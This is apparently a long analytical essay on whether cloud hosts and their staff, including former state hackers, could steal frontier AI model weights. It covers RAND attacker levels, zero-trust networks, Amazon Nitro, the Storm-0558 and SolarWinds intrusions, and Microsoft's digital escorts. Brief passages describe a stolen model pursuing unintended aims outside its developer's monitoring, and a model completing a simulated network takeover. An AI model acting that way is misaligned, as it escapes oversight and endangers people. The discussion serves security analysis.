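Karnofsky's argument from proportion doesn't require strong controls. If the main danger comes from individual terrorists and small groups, as he thought in late 2025, security that keeps out most opportunistic attackers keeps the weights from most of the people who pose that danger. A large American host that stole Claude would presumably do so to compete with Anthropic and would have good reason to keep the copy to itself, so the theft would seriously harm Anthropic without helping terrorists.

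Habryka largely agreed but still thought it was fair to worry about espionage by competitors. Karnofsky's later account of the evidence also supports the view that the danger was modest at the time. Nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk from the models it covered was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial.

The argument applies only when a company authorizes the operation and keeps the copy secret. It does not cover a lone employee who sells the file, because the seller can't control what the buyer does with it. Nor does it cover a recruited employee who hands the file to a foreign state.

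Karnofsky said that theft by a host could matter more once models became more capable, and they have. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recorded that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), rud.is reports that Anthropic still rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low in August 2026, but with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's report had no chapter on offensive hacking and gave it no formal rating, yet rud.is considers it the largest single cause of the changes in the report, including those to the appendix on weight security.

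The safeguards on the newest models make a stolen copy more valuable. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of Claude from December 2025 to August 2026, all of it involving Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Claude Fable or Claude Mythos, newer models whose safeguards greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful hacking tasks. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed, but even if the safeguards explain the absence of cases, they work only on the copies that Anthropic controls. A criminal who bought stolen weights could get a capability that no paying customer has.

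A stolen model's capability matters less if Google is the thief, because the added harm depends on how much better the model is than those the thief already has. Google trains its own frontier models, so a copy of a released Claude model would add little to the harm Google could do. The difference could be larger for a smaller host or an unreleased model. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has one such model, which it calls Model 2 and has no plans to release.

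Karnofsky's calculation also left out harms that don't involve terrorists. A stolen model could speed up a rival's AI research, as Greenblatt had warned. Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as low, but rud.is sees less confidence behind the rating because the models have outgrown Anthropic's best task-based tests. A stolen model might also do damage by pursuing aims that nobody intended, and it would run without Anthropic's monitoring. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that such aims lead to catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

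The argument is still somewhat persuasive about theft by Google, but much less so about theft by an employee who could sell the weights. This is consistent with Anthropic's own recommendations. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company now recommends that the whole industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4 as a standard. Anthropic has not promised to follow this advice on its own.

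Karnofsky argues for moving slowly partly because he thinks protection against the best-resourced states would require extreme measures that a fast-moving AI company could not adopt in the near term. He also worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from duller improvements that protect against many threats at once. These are good reasons to put other work first, but they don't make the present controls stronger.

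### Whether the world is better off with secure weights

Habryka was unsure whether strong security is good for the world, because the prospect of theft may slow the race to build expensive models, and theft itself gives outsiders a way to inspect them. He repeated a saying that "bad cybersecurity is the poor man's auditing agreement". A government that feared a secret model could examine stolen weights and intervene before it was too late. He called this a terrible solution, but doubted that a better one would come along soon.

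The prospect of theft has not visibly discouraged Anthropic, which has agreed to spend more than $100 billion with each of Amazon and Google. It might have spent even more if it had felt safer, but the effect on the race looks small. If theft served as a form of auditing, the auditors would be whoever is best at stealing, and they could also run the copied model without safeguards. External review has many limits, but it does not create that danger. A host would be an especially poor auditor of this kind, because it could not report what it found without admitting that it had stolen a competitor's model.

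## What former state hackers could still do as cloud employees

Dave Kasten warned that hosts employ former state hackers, for whom attacking a zero-trust network was "part of the cost of doing business". This is one of his opponents' better arguments, so he had no reason to exaggerate it. But he gave no examples or source, and he did not say how many such people the hosts employ or what work they do there.

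Kasten's remark applies more narrowly than it seems to, because his example was a zero-trust network. Habryka had been writing about a zero-trust relationship between developer and host, and Kasten objected that "implement zero trust" is not an adequate description of a defence against a company like Amazon. Someone who can beat a zero-trust network may be able to get around a host's internal rules, but that skill doesn't necessarily help them defeat a chip built to keep the host out.

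### Why a state can treat a network as an expense

Kasten's phrase implies that a zero-trust network makes a state's operation slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it. RAND gives a reason to believe this. A state can reuse tools it has already paid for, so another attack costs it far less than the total cost of everything the attack requires. People often judge an attack's difficulty by that total, which might include $500,000 to buy or develop a way to run code through someone's Chrome browser.

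The figures below come from RAND's definitions and are rough upper limits on the size of these operations in each category. RAND reprinted them in a later report on protecting AI companies' research methods.

| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3, outside group | 10 experienced security professionals | several months | up to $1 million | major attack infrastructure, but no access to the target |
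| OC3, insider | significantly less expertise than the outside group | not specified | significantly fewer resources than the outside group | significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4 | 100, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | a year | up to $10 million | vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | years | up to $1 billion | state infrastructure and access developed over decades |

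An OC4 operation has a budget of $10 million for a hundred people over a year, or $100,000 each, which would hardly pay an experienced American engineer. Its strength must therefore come mostly from what the state already had before the operation began. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can run more than 100 operations of this size every year. Sella Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that most countries can manage nothing beyond OC4, but that a few run such operations routinely.

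That routine is the "business" in Kasten's phrase, which describes a state better than a hacker who has left its service. A state can accept a failed attempt or a discovered tool because it has other operations, but a former hacker who now works for a cloud company and wants one particular file has no others.

### What the operator keeps

At a security conference in January 2016, Rob Joyce, who then ran the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave an unusually open account of how state teams work. He played down zero-days (unknown software flaws) and said the teams rely more on persistence. He described them studying a network until they understand it better than its designers and defenders do, then using any gap they find, even a small or temporary one. Joyce had a reason to draw attention away from his agency's stock of zero-days, so his ranking of methods deserves some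 caution. His description of patient study is easier to accept, since it gave defenders useful advice.

If he was right, a state hacker keeps much of what makes them good after leaving the job. A former operator still knows which small mistakes matter, how defenders usually notice an intruder and when to wait. RAND's later report treats former employees as a distinct way for AI companies to lose research ideas, because people remember ideas after they leave. Former operators remember tradecraft too, although the law may forbid them to use or disclose it. They may also know people who sell security flaws or who would recognise the value of a stolen model.

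Former state hackers no longer have the state's stock of unknown flaws or its means of replenishing it. Nevo described two of those means. Chinese rules require researchers and companies with any presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hacking units. A sufficiently capable team can also break into the channels through which people report flaws to software makers and read a steady supply of new ones. One person can still find a zero-day, but Nevo considers it hard because honest researchers are looking for the same flaws and tell the maker first.

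Former state hackers also lose the colleagues and servers they had in government. The SolarWinds campaign, which investigators attributed to Russian intelligence, relied on people who controlled the intrusions by hand in more than 200 organisations for months.

A state team working from abroad can often fail and try again, but an employee who sets off an alarm may not get another try, because the employer knows who they are and where they live. RAND scored each method of attack by the chance that a single operation would succeed, and noted that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance and the attempts were independent, a team that could try 20 times would have about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

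### What a job at the host adds

A job at the cloud provider can make up for several of these losses. Joyce's teams had to spend a long time learning a network from outside, while a new engineer at a cloud company gets documentation and training, and can ask colleagues how things work. The engineer also gets a legitimate account, and activity on it looks normal as long as it resembles ordinary work. Some jobs also give the employee a reason to enter the data hall.

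Former state hackers who work for a host may even regain some of their access to undisclosed software flaws. Outsiders report flaws to hosts, and the hosts' own researchers look for more. An employee on the team that handles these reports could learn of a weakness in the host's software before anyone has fixed it, while a state would have to break in to see the same reports.

How much any of this helps depends on the person's job. Large cloud companies divide work finely, so a former intelligence hacker who maintains a billing system may be hardly closer to reaching the weights than an outsider. A hacking background is most worrying in jobs that already involve the machines that run the model or the systems that control access to those machines. Only the host knows how many people with the relevant background hold such jobs, and even the host may not know exactly what a former intelligence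 officer used to do.

### Where these attackers fall on RAND's scale

RAND puts insiders at OC3, but its definition doesn't fit a former state hacker well. It describes people with much less expertise but much more access than a criminal group, such as a senior member of the developer's research team. A former state hacker may have both the expertise and the access. RAND asks readers to choose the category that "best fits" an operation, and describes the categories as thresholds on a continuum.

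A lone employee with this background has the people, time and money of an attacker at OC3 or below, but might be skilled enough to belong to a hundred-person OC4 team. Rating the employee as OC3 is defensible if the lack of colleagues, tools and second chances matters most, and it fits most cases reasonably well. It could be too low for someone whose job already puts them past defences that would otherwise take a large team to breach.

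RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates in OC3 because the two cost about the same to defend against, even though the necessary measures overlap only partly. Nevo explained that both can get past the first line of defence, the syndicate because it may have zero-days and the employee because they are already inside. A former state hacker working for a cloud provider could get past it either way. Calling this person "only OC3" is therefore limited evidence of the threat they pose, because the label reflects RAND's estimate of the cost of defending against a different insider, one who works for the developer.

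A team acting with the host's approval is harder to assign to an OC level. The OC4 budget of ten million dollars is less than a hundredth of one per cent of what Anthropic has agreed to spend with Amazon, so a large host could afford it. The host could also assign a hundred skilled people, but that would be foolish because any of them could reveal the operation. It would also need fewer people, since OC4 teams use specialists in human intelligence and physical operations to gain access that the host already has. The host carries the data centre's traffic on equipment it controls, and if it designed the chip, its engineers may know that hardware better than any foreign agency does.

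The host's executives can give the team a plausible reason to be in the building but, unlike a state, can't protect anyone from prosecution if the theft is discovered. Such a team might have fewer people than OC3 assumes, as much money as OC4 assumes, and better access to the site than most OC5 operations get. No single level describes that very well. OC4 is a reasonable guess if one level is necessary, though someone who gives access more weight could argue for a higher one.

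The estimates of the experts RAND consulted were much closer for less capable attackers (OC1 to OC3) than for the most capable (OC4 and OC5). The experts also agreed fairly well about ordinary digital attacks, but their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, which matter a great deal when the attacker works for the host. According to Nevo, some thought standard industry practice would stop even the most capable state, while others thought nothing physically possible would. He thought the evidence ruled out the first view and that the second went slightly too far, because states have sometimes failed to get information they wanted. The experts did agree that insiders were a significant source of risk.

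### What is publicly known about the people

There is no public count of former state hackers at cloud companies, but the number could be considerable because governments train so many people. RAND cites a US defence budget for 2020 that included at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations and another $2.6 billion for training, and many of the people trained will eventually look for other work. The best-known recruits from government are senior figures. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, came from the FBI, and in 2020 the company appointed Keith Alexander, a former director of the NSA, to its board. Such senior appointments are weak evidence of how many former operators work as engineers, let alone on the machines that run AI models.

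Hosts have good reason to hire former state hackers, because people who used to break into networks are well placed to find their weaknesses. Joyce moved to defence and became the NSA's director of cybersecurity. He and Anthropic's Jason Clinton later contributed to a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which aims to protect AI systems from the most capable states. Nothing on record suggests that former intelligence staff steal from their employers more often than other engineers. The known cases show what is possible, but there are far too few to estimate how often such theft happens.

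Project Raven shows how former operators can regain state backing by working for another government. Reuters reported in 2019 that more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives had worked on this programme in Abu Dhabi, helping the United Arab Emirates spy on other governments, militants and human rights activists. The Emirates gave these skilled and experienced operatives money, official protection and a tool for breaking into iPhones, bought from a foreign vendor. In 2021 three of the Americans agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to resolve US criminal charges.

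For hosted weights, Project Raven is mostly relevant to the risk from cloud employees whom a state recruits. A new state sponsor could give a former operator tools and support that a lone employee lacks, but the arrangement would be harder to keep secret. Lori Stroud, who had worked for the NSA before joining Raven, objected when she found Americans among its targets and later told Reuters about the programme.

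Peter Williams was not employed by a state when he sold parts of hacking tools to a Russian broker that advertised the Russian government among its customers. He was the general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence company L3Harris that makes hacking tools, and had earlier worked at the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence agency, according to iTnews' *Seven years' prison for Australian who sold zero-days to Russia*. Over three years he took at least eight components of these tools, which Trenchant sold only to the US government and select allies, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*.

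Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026) reports that Williams signed several written contracts that provided payment for the components and then periodic payments for follow-on support. iTnews puts the price at $4 million in cryptocurrency, but the prosecutor said "up to $4 million" in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia. The court ordered Williams to forfeit $1.3 million, so he may also have received less than the full price. He admitted costing his employer an estimated $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, and the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker, Operation Zero, and its owner.

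Williams's case is weak evidence about what former intelligence staff could do with their skills. He was a senior manager who stole his own company's products and sent them out by encrypted means, which doesn't take a government hacker's training. The case is better evidence that a trusted insider can keep stealing for a long time. Williams had worked for an intelligence agency and ran a business where secrecy was essential, yet he stole for about three years. Model weights are much bulkier than components of a hacking tool, so a cloud employee would probably find the copying harder to hide.

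Background checks are therefore useful but limited. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting, in which the upper levels include interviews with the candidate and their references, and a second person is present for the most sensitive work. They describe this as the closest private companies can feasibly come to a government security clearance. They leave open whether this would be enough against the most capable states or companies would need the government's help.

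### North Korean job applicants

A state can also send its own people to apply for jobs. Amazon stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean operatives from joining between April 2024 and late 2025, according to its chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt. ITPro's *Amazon CSO Stephen Schmidt says the company has rejected more than 1,800* reports that one got in before Amazon discovered the deception. Amazon uses an AI model to look for links to nearly 200 high-risk institutions, anomalies across applications and geographic inconsistencies, and people then check the results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Over 1,800 North Korean applicants flood Amazon*.

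The attempts are becoming more frequent, but reports differ on how fast. The Independent describes a rise of nearly a third over a year, while Tom's Hardware gives 27 per cent per quarter, which would multiply the number by about 2.6 over a year. Both figures depend on what Amazon detects, so better screening would raise them even if the number of applicants stayed the same.

These applicants are a poor match for the attacker Kasten had in mind. Schmidt says they typically want to be hired and paid so their wages can fund North Korea's weapons programmes. They look for remote IT jobs, which would not normally put them near a server. But the campaign shows that a state is willing to send many people through a cloud company's ordinary hiring process, and that at least one of them succeeded. An intelligence service that wanted model weights would presumably send fewer candidates with better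 cover stories, or approach someone who already had the right job. Amazon's 1,800 rejections are weak evidence of how well it would handle either approach.

### Whether AI makes the skill less scarce

Kasten's warning rests on the assumption that the dangerous employees are the few with a particular past. That assumption is weaker if AI systems can give anyone the same skills. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The Institute had it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to full control, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

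The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The test therefore left out much of what distinguishes a state hacker, who has to stay unnoticed among people looking for intruders. The task was also small by the standards of RAND's scale, on which an OC4 operation can use a hundred people for a year, or roughly 200,000 working hours. But many copies of an AI system can run at once, and developers have released more capable models since April, so the result is better read as a minimum of what AI can do.

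*Closing the AI Security Gap* goes further and argues that the newest systems may now rival some of the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. It judges the security of leading AI companies to be broadly equivalent to SL3, which RAND meant to protect against criminal syndicates and insiders. If both judgements are right, it is also harder to classify ordinary insiders as OC3. RAND put them there because it assumed they have access but relatively little expertise, and a capable AI system could supply some of the expertise a technician lacks.

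A technician would still have trouble getting that help. Anthropic limits how much its strongest models will help ordinary users with hacking, and someone who asked Claude to help steal its own weights would leave evidence with Anthropic. A model that runs on the thief's own computer avoids this, but may be less capable. The host's security engineers, however, might be approved to use less restricted versions for their normal work. Some of them are presumably the former state hackers Kasten was talking about, so AI may add most to the abilities of people who were already highly skilled.

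The same systems could also help the host catch them. Joyce said in 2016 that an intruder's nightmare was a defender who recorded everything that crossed the network and read the records. Few companies could afford enough people to do that, and AI makes the reading much cheaper. This monitoring would help against a lone employee who can't alter the records, but much less against a team whose managers decide what the system looks for.

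## Whether a zero-trust network stops the people who run it

Companies used to check users mainly when they entered the network, so an intruder who got past that check could often move from one machine to the next. A zero-trust network checks every request instead. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, advises companies to assume that an attacker is already inside. That assumption seems right for a cloud provider that employs former state hackers, but some of those employees may maintain the checks themselves.

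### How a request gets through

Suppose an engineer at a cloud provider wants to restart a server that runs a developer's model. Her request goes to an enforcement point, a gateway that blocks access to the server until it receives an approval. The gateway forwards the request to a policy engine, the program that decides whether to approve it.

The engine first checks who is making the request, which usually requires a password and a second proof of identity. It also checks her laptop, including whether the company manages it and whether its software is up to date. It compares the request with the rules for her role, and may take into account the time of day, her location and how she normally behaves. If it approves the request, another component, the policy administrator, creates a credential for this session and signals the gateway to open the connection. The engine logs the decision either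 way, and the system can close the connection later if she does something unusual.

In a zero-trust network, permission to restart a server does not include permission to read its disk. Rose and colleagues expect a well-built zero-trust network to keep an employee, or someone using the employee's account, away from anything outside the employee's normal work. A former intelligence hacker who maintains a billing system would therefore face a real obstacle to reaching model weights.

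A zero-trust network does much less to stop people whose normal work is close to the weights. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious insider may still reach whatever their account is allowed to reach, and they expect attackers to target the accounts with the most useful access. They compare the space behind a gateway to the departure area of an airport, where everyone has passed the checkpoint and nobody checks them again. Designers can shrink this space by moving the gateway closer to the server, but someone still has to maintain both.

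### What the checks rest on

Anyone who can rewrite the policy engine's rules can give themselves access. Rose and colleagues list this among the threats to a zero-trust network and recommend that companies log and audit every change to the rules. An audit should deter a lone administrator, as long as someone else reads the log and the administrator can't edit it.

The network also relies on signing keys. When a user logs in, the identity system issues a token, a digital pass that the user's computer shows to other systems, and signs it with a secret key. The other systems accept any token with a valid signature, so whoever has the key can make a token in anyone's name. A host can keep the key in special hardware that signs tokens but never releases the key, which makes it hard for one employee to copy. If the key sometimes passes through ordinary memory or files, an engineer whose job is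 to examine those files might be able to copy it without help.

Build systems turn programmers' code into the software that runs on the servers, and sign it so that the servers can verify it is genuine. A change made before signing therefore reaches the servers with the host's valid signature. Careful hosts have a second engineer review each code change, but the build system's administrators may be able to bypass the review.

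The number of people needed to misuse any of these systems depends on how the host has organised the work, which a developer can rarely see from outside. The number matters less in a sanctioned operation, because the organisers can choose everyone they need.

### What state hackers have done to identity and build systems

Russian intelligence exploited the weakness of build systems in the SolarWinds campaign. SolarWinds sold network-monitoring software, and the hackers altered it during the build, so the company signed the malicious version and sent it to customers as an ordinary update, starting in March 2020. The attack became public in December, when the security company FireEye traced its own break-in to the software.

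The hackers also forged logins once they were inside some of the victims' networks. ProPublica reports that a Microsoft engineer had repeatedly warned the company about a product flaw that Russian state hackers later exploited in one of the largest cyberattacks in history. Microsoft defended its decision not to fix the flaw, saying the issue had been reviewed several times.

The theft of a Microsoft signing key, which came to light in 2023, is better documented. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, gives the fullest account in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that the Board links to China, used the key to forge login tokens and read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The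 group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Several failures at Microsoft made this possible. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. But the company replaced such keys by hand, stopped doing so after a large outage in 2021, and had no alert for old keys that were still active. The key should have opened only consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens let it open company and government accounts too.

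The first known access was on 15 May 2023, and the State Department noticed something odd on 15 June. The intrusion may have started earlier, but Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. The Department's security team had written its own alert, "Big Yellow Taxi", which relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft took about ten more days to realise that someone was forging tokens with its key.

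Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key when the Board finished its review in March 2024. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key when it was created and an enemy with a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023, the company had publicly named a more likely cause, but it soon found that it had no evidence for this explanation and took six months to correct the statement. The Board judged Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and found that other large cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked.

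Microsoft disclosed another intrusion in January 2024, this time by the Russian intelligence group it calls Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft said the group got in in late November by guessing the password of an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity, and that its security team discovered the intrusion on 12 January. The group read senior employees' email. In March Microsoft added that the group had also reached some source code and internal systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that this came months after the Storm-0558 intrusion. Gaps such as forgotten test accounts tend to survive a move to zero trust, during which Rose and colleagues expected most companies to run old and new arrangements side by side.

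Since then the public has had less information. The US government dissolved the Board in early 2025, according to the Atlantic Council. The Council cites Oracle's statements about an incident in May of that year as an example of how companies can refuse to acknowledge a problem or explain it to customers. In July 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz reported a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, widely used software that gives isolated programs access to Nvidia's AI chips. The flaw could let a program escape its isolation, and it affected customers whichever cloud they used. Neither case has been established as a state break-in, but the Nvidia flaw shows that the software around AI chips has weaknesses that a better identity system would not remove.

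### What break-ins by outsiders imply about staff

In all three campaigns the intruders came from outside and spent much of their effort getting what an employee already has. Storm-0558 entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through an engineer at a company that Microsoft had bought. The hackers had probably compromised the engineer's device before the purchase, and Microsoft then gave the engineer a company login. A token captured from the device gave them an employee's access to the network, which a real engineer could have had from the first day of work. They used it to look for documents about how Microsoft manages identities.

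A real engineer might not have been able to do the rest. Google links earlier attacks to Storm-0558, and told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the group behind them was well resourced and knew login systems deeply. Researchers have tracked Storm-0558 for more than 20 years. An employee working alone has no such team. Microsoft's list of 46 hypotheses included an insider, but that reflects how little Microsoft knew and is not evidence that an insider was involved.

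FireEye and the State Department were customers of the compromised companies, and each detected an intrusion that its supplier had missed. AI developers might not be able to do the same for their weights. The State Department could catch Storm-0558 because the hackers read the mail through the ordinary email service, which logged each access. Someone who copied the weights from a layer below the developer's software would not have to send it any requests, so the developer's own logs might not record the theft.

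Weights can also be easier for a host to protect than email. An email system gives messages to anyone who presents the right identity, so an attacker only needs to forge one. A server holding weights can be built without any command that outputs the contents of its memory, in which case even the most powerful administrator's identity, real or forged, cannot be used to extract them.

### Amazon's claim of zero operator access

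Amazon has built much of its cloud, AWS, around this idea. Anthony Liguori, a senior AWS engineer, explains the design in the company blog post *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*. Most commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the machine, but Amazon's Nitro System, launched in 2017, has no equivalent of the all-powerful "root" user. Staff can maintain a server only through a short list of administrative commands, none of which can read customer data. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, dedicated Nitro hardware handles the server's external connections, and one component, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and the systems that manage it.

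Amazon makes seven specific claims about Nitro servers in normal service:

- No Amazon employee can log in to the server.
- No administrative command can reach customer content on it.
- No employee can reach customer content on the server's own storage or on encrypted storage volumes.
- No employee can read encrypted data as it crosses the network.
- Every use of an administrative command requires proof of identity and permission.
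- Amazon logs every use.
- The server runs only tested and signed software that an authorised deployment service has installed, and no employee can put code on it directly.

Amazon hired the British security company NCC Group to examine these claims. In the resulting report, the French version of which is titled *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, Redford and Kuan (2023) concluded that the design fully supported all seven. They found no other way for Amazon's operators to interact with the servers, and no emergency procedure for switching off the protections.

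Their account also covers hostile operators. An operator's token works only for particular resources and soon expires. Quotas limit how many resources an operator can affect in a given period. Amazon monitors the log continuously for suspicious patterns, and its internal "red team", employees who simulate attacks, regularly tests whether anyone responds. Redford and Kuan say the worst a malicious user could do would be comparable to a small hardware failure, in which some customers would lose a server for a while but the attacker would not get their data.

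This is the best answer to Kasten's warning about former state hackers. Their skill lies largely in moving through a network until they control an account with enough power, and Nitro is supposed to ensure that no such account exists. Nitro's design also weakens Habryka's premise that an executive could obtain the weights by giving a team physical access to the machines. The team could stand beside a server and still have no way to log in, although it might attack the hardware instead.

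### What NCC Group checked

Redford and Kuan reviewed Nitro's design. They interviewed several of its senior engineers, including the lead engineer, and used an Amazon system to read internal documents, without taking copies. They did no practical testing and did not examine in depth how Amazon had implemented the components. They say they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what Amazon told them or confirm that the real system matches the design.

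They also left out physical security, the Nitro hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and the software that runs on the cards. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes the physical security, which includes at least two rounds of two-factor authentication before staff can enter a data centre floor and routine audits of who has entered. These rules are sensible, but any independent review of them would have to come from another source.

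The exclusions matter because the hypervisor manages the server's memory, and its code can contain mistakes even if its design is flawless. A review of the design can rule out an official back door, to the extent that Amazon's documents are complete. It is little evidence of whether someone with a government hacker's training, and perhaps access to the source code, could find a mistake to exploit.

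Some of Redford and Kuan's conclusions also rest on incentives. They argue that access to customers' data runs against Amazon's commercial interests and that its employees have no reason to want it. They also cite the incentives of authorised staff in concluding that nobody, even with a Nitro developer's access, could insert unauthorised functions into the software. This reasoning seems fair for a typical customer, but it is less reassuring for a developer whose models compete with Amazon's own, and it does not apply to an employee who works for a foreign state.

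The review is still fairly strong evidence that an ordinary Amazon operator cannot read a customer's memory on request. Few companies let outsiders examine the internal design of such a system, and a fundamental gap, such as a maintenance login for senior staff, would probably have come up. The review is much weaker evidence that the most skilled insiders cannot do so.

### Whether the protection reaches the accelerators

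A running model's weights sit in the accelerators' memory. Liguori describes Nitro as the platform beneath all of Amazon's modern rental servers, which should include those with accelerators. But he does not mention accelerators, and his examples concern the rented machine's memory, processors and storage.

The accelerator could expose model weights even if the rest of the server behaves as Amazon claims. It has its own firmware, which someone has to write and update. Engineers who investigate faulty chips presumably need diagnostic tools, and one that reads memory would be useful to a thief. Large models also spread their weights over many chips, which constantly exchange data. Amazon's claim about network traffic covers encrypted data, so it doesn't mean that every link between chips is encrypted. A review that ended in early 2023 also couldn't have covered the Trainium2 chips, which Amazon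 released later.

Amazon may have good answers to all of this internally. It designs both Nitro and the Trainium chips, so it could apply the same rules to both, and it has commercial reasons to do so. But the published claims don't establish that it has.

Nitro protects whoever rents a server from the people who operate it. When Amazon resells Claude through Bedrock, the team using the server may be another Amazon team, which needs separate restrictions. Amazon says it also built Mantle, its newer software for running models on Bedrock, without operator access. It has extended the approach to other services, including Amazon EKS, which manages customers' programs across many servers. AWS says NCC Group later reviewed EKS. EKS customers who turn on audit logs can see what Amazon's staff do through the service's main interface. A developer would benefit from the same visibility into everything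 that accesses its weights.

### Google and Microsoft

Google rebuilt much of its identity system after Operation Aurora, a 2009 Chinese hacking campaign that the Cyber Safety Review Board links to Storm-0558. Where possible, Google now records each token in a database when issuing it, and rejects tokens forged with a genuine key because they have no entry there. Google also replaces keys automatically, has moved to zero-trust networks and protects its identity systems with hardware login keys. Amazon instead has the customer's software sign each request separately, so a captured signature can authorise only that one action.

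These measures would probably have stopped or greatly limited the Storm-0558 intrusion, and they also make attacks by employees harder. An engineer who copied a key from Google would still have to get a false entry into the database, which should be someone else's responsibility.

Google also has controls on its own staff. Binary Authorization for Borg checks that software has been reviewed before it runs on Google's internal servers. Customers can use Access Transparency to see when Google's staff handle their data, and Access Approval to require their own consent first. These tools give a developer more to check than a promise that no access exists, but Google writes the records, and they are less useful if data leaves by a route that the software doesn't classify as access.

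Under Microsoft's Lockbox process, a company employee in the United States reviews requests before the work goes ahead, according to a spokesperson who declined to give ProPublica details. Microsoft announced a broad security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, so the Board's harsh verdict may be out of date. The verdict gives some support to Habryka's remark that Microsoft had a weaker reputation than Amazon or Google, although the Board examined Microsoft's identity systems and Habryka was writing about its data centres.

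### Digital escorts

Microsoft's work for the US Defense Department is revealing evidence of how staff access works in practice. The Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents, but Microsoft relied on engineers around the world, including in China. For nearly a decade, it reconciled this with the requirement by using "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who typed in commands on the foreign engineers' behalf.

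ProPublica reported in July 2025 that engineers in China maintained government systems through escorts in the United States. An engineer filed a maintenance request, an escort picked it up, and the two met in a video call. The engineer briefly explained the job and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system, often with little inspection. One contractor had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these sessions a month. It advertised the job from $18 an hour and required a security clearance, but treated technical skills only as desirable.

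Formally, every change involved two people, one of them an escort with government clearance, but the escorts often could not tell what the commands did. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one of them said. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort wouldn't recognise a harmful program with an innocent name. He said the arrangement provided "a recording and a witness", and thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

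Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems and that escorts received specific training. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the escort arrangement, pointed to audit logs and other safeguards and considered the remaining risk minimal. Nobody has shown that an engineer used the arrangement to attack the US government.

An escort who was asked whether a malicious update would be caught answered "Absolutely", but had no idea whether it would be caught before it did damage. Late discovery is still useful for many kinds of sabotage because the victim can repair the system, but a developer whose weights have been copied can't get the copy back. Logs and recordings therefore protect weights mainly by deterring theft, and they deter an employee who lives near the data centre more than one who can count on a foreign government's protection.

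The Defense Department also knew little about the escorts. John Sherman, its former chief information officer, said he probably should have known about them. Microsoft said it had told the government, but ProPublica later obtained a 2025 security plan in which the company did not mention its operations in China or any foreign engineers. ProPublica reports that Pentagon officials did not notice the practice under three presidents. An AI developer that trusts its host's documents could miss something similar, since even a customer with the Pentagon's power and its own security rules missed this.

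Nextgov's *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems* (2025) reports that Microsoft soon promised to stop using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud. In September, according to ProPublica, the Department banned the use of China-based staff on its systems and required companies to keep a record of maintenance by foreign engineers. ProPublica also reports that Microsoft confirmed using a similar arrangement in another government cloud but would not say whether it would keep using escorts.

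Microsoft's use of escorts weakens Kasten's argument that companies trusted with secret government work must be very good at controlling insiders. Microsoft was one of those companies, and it chose escorts because they were cheaper than hiring enough qualified Americans. Indy Crowley, the manager who proposed them to the government, called them "the path of least resistance". The case doesn't show how Microsoft maintains the machines that run Claude, because the escorts worked on systems for data just below the classified level, and AI servers may have a smaller and more skilled maintenance staff.

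### Whether the controls bind the company

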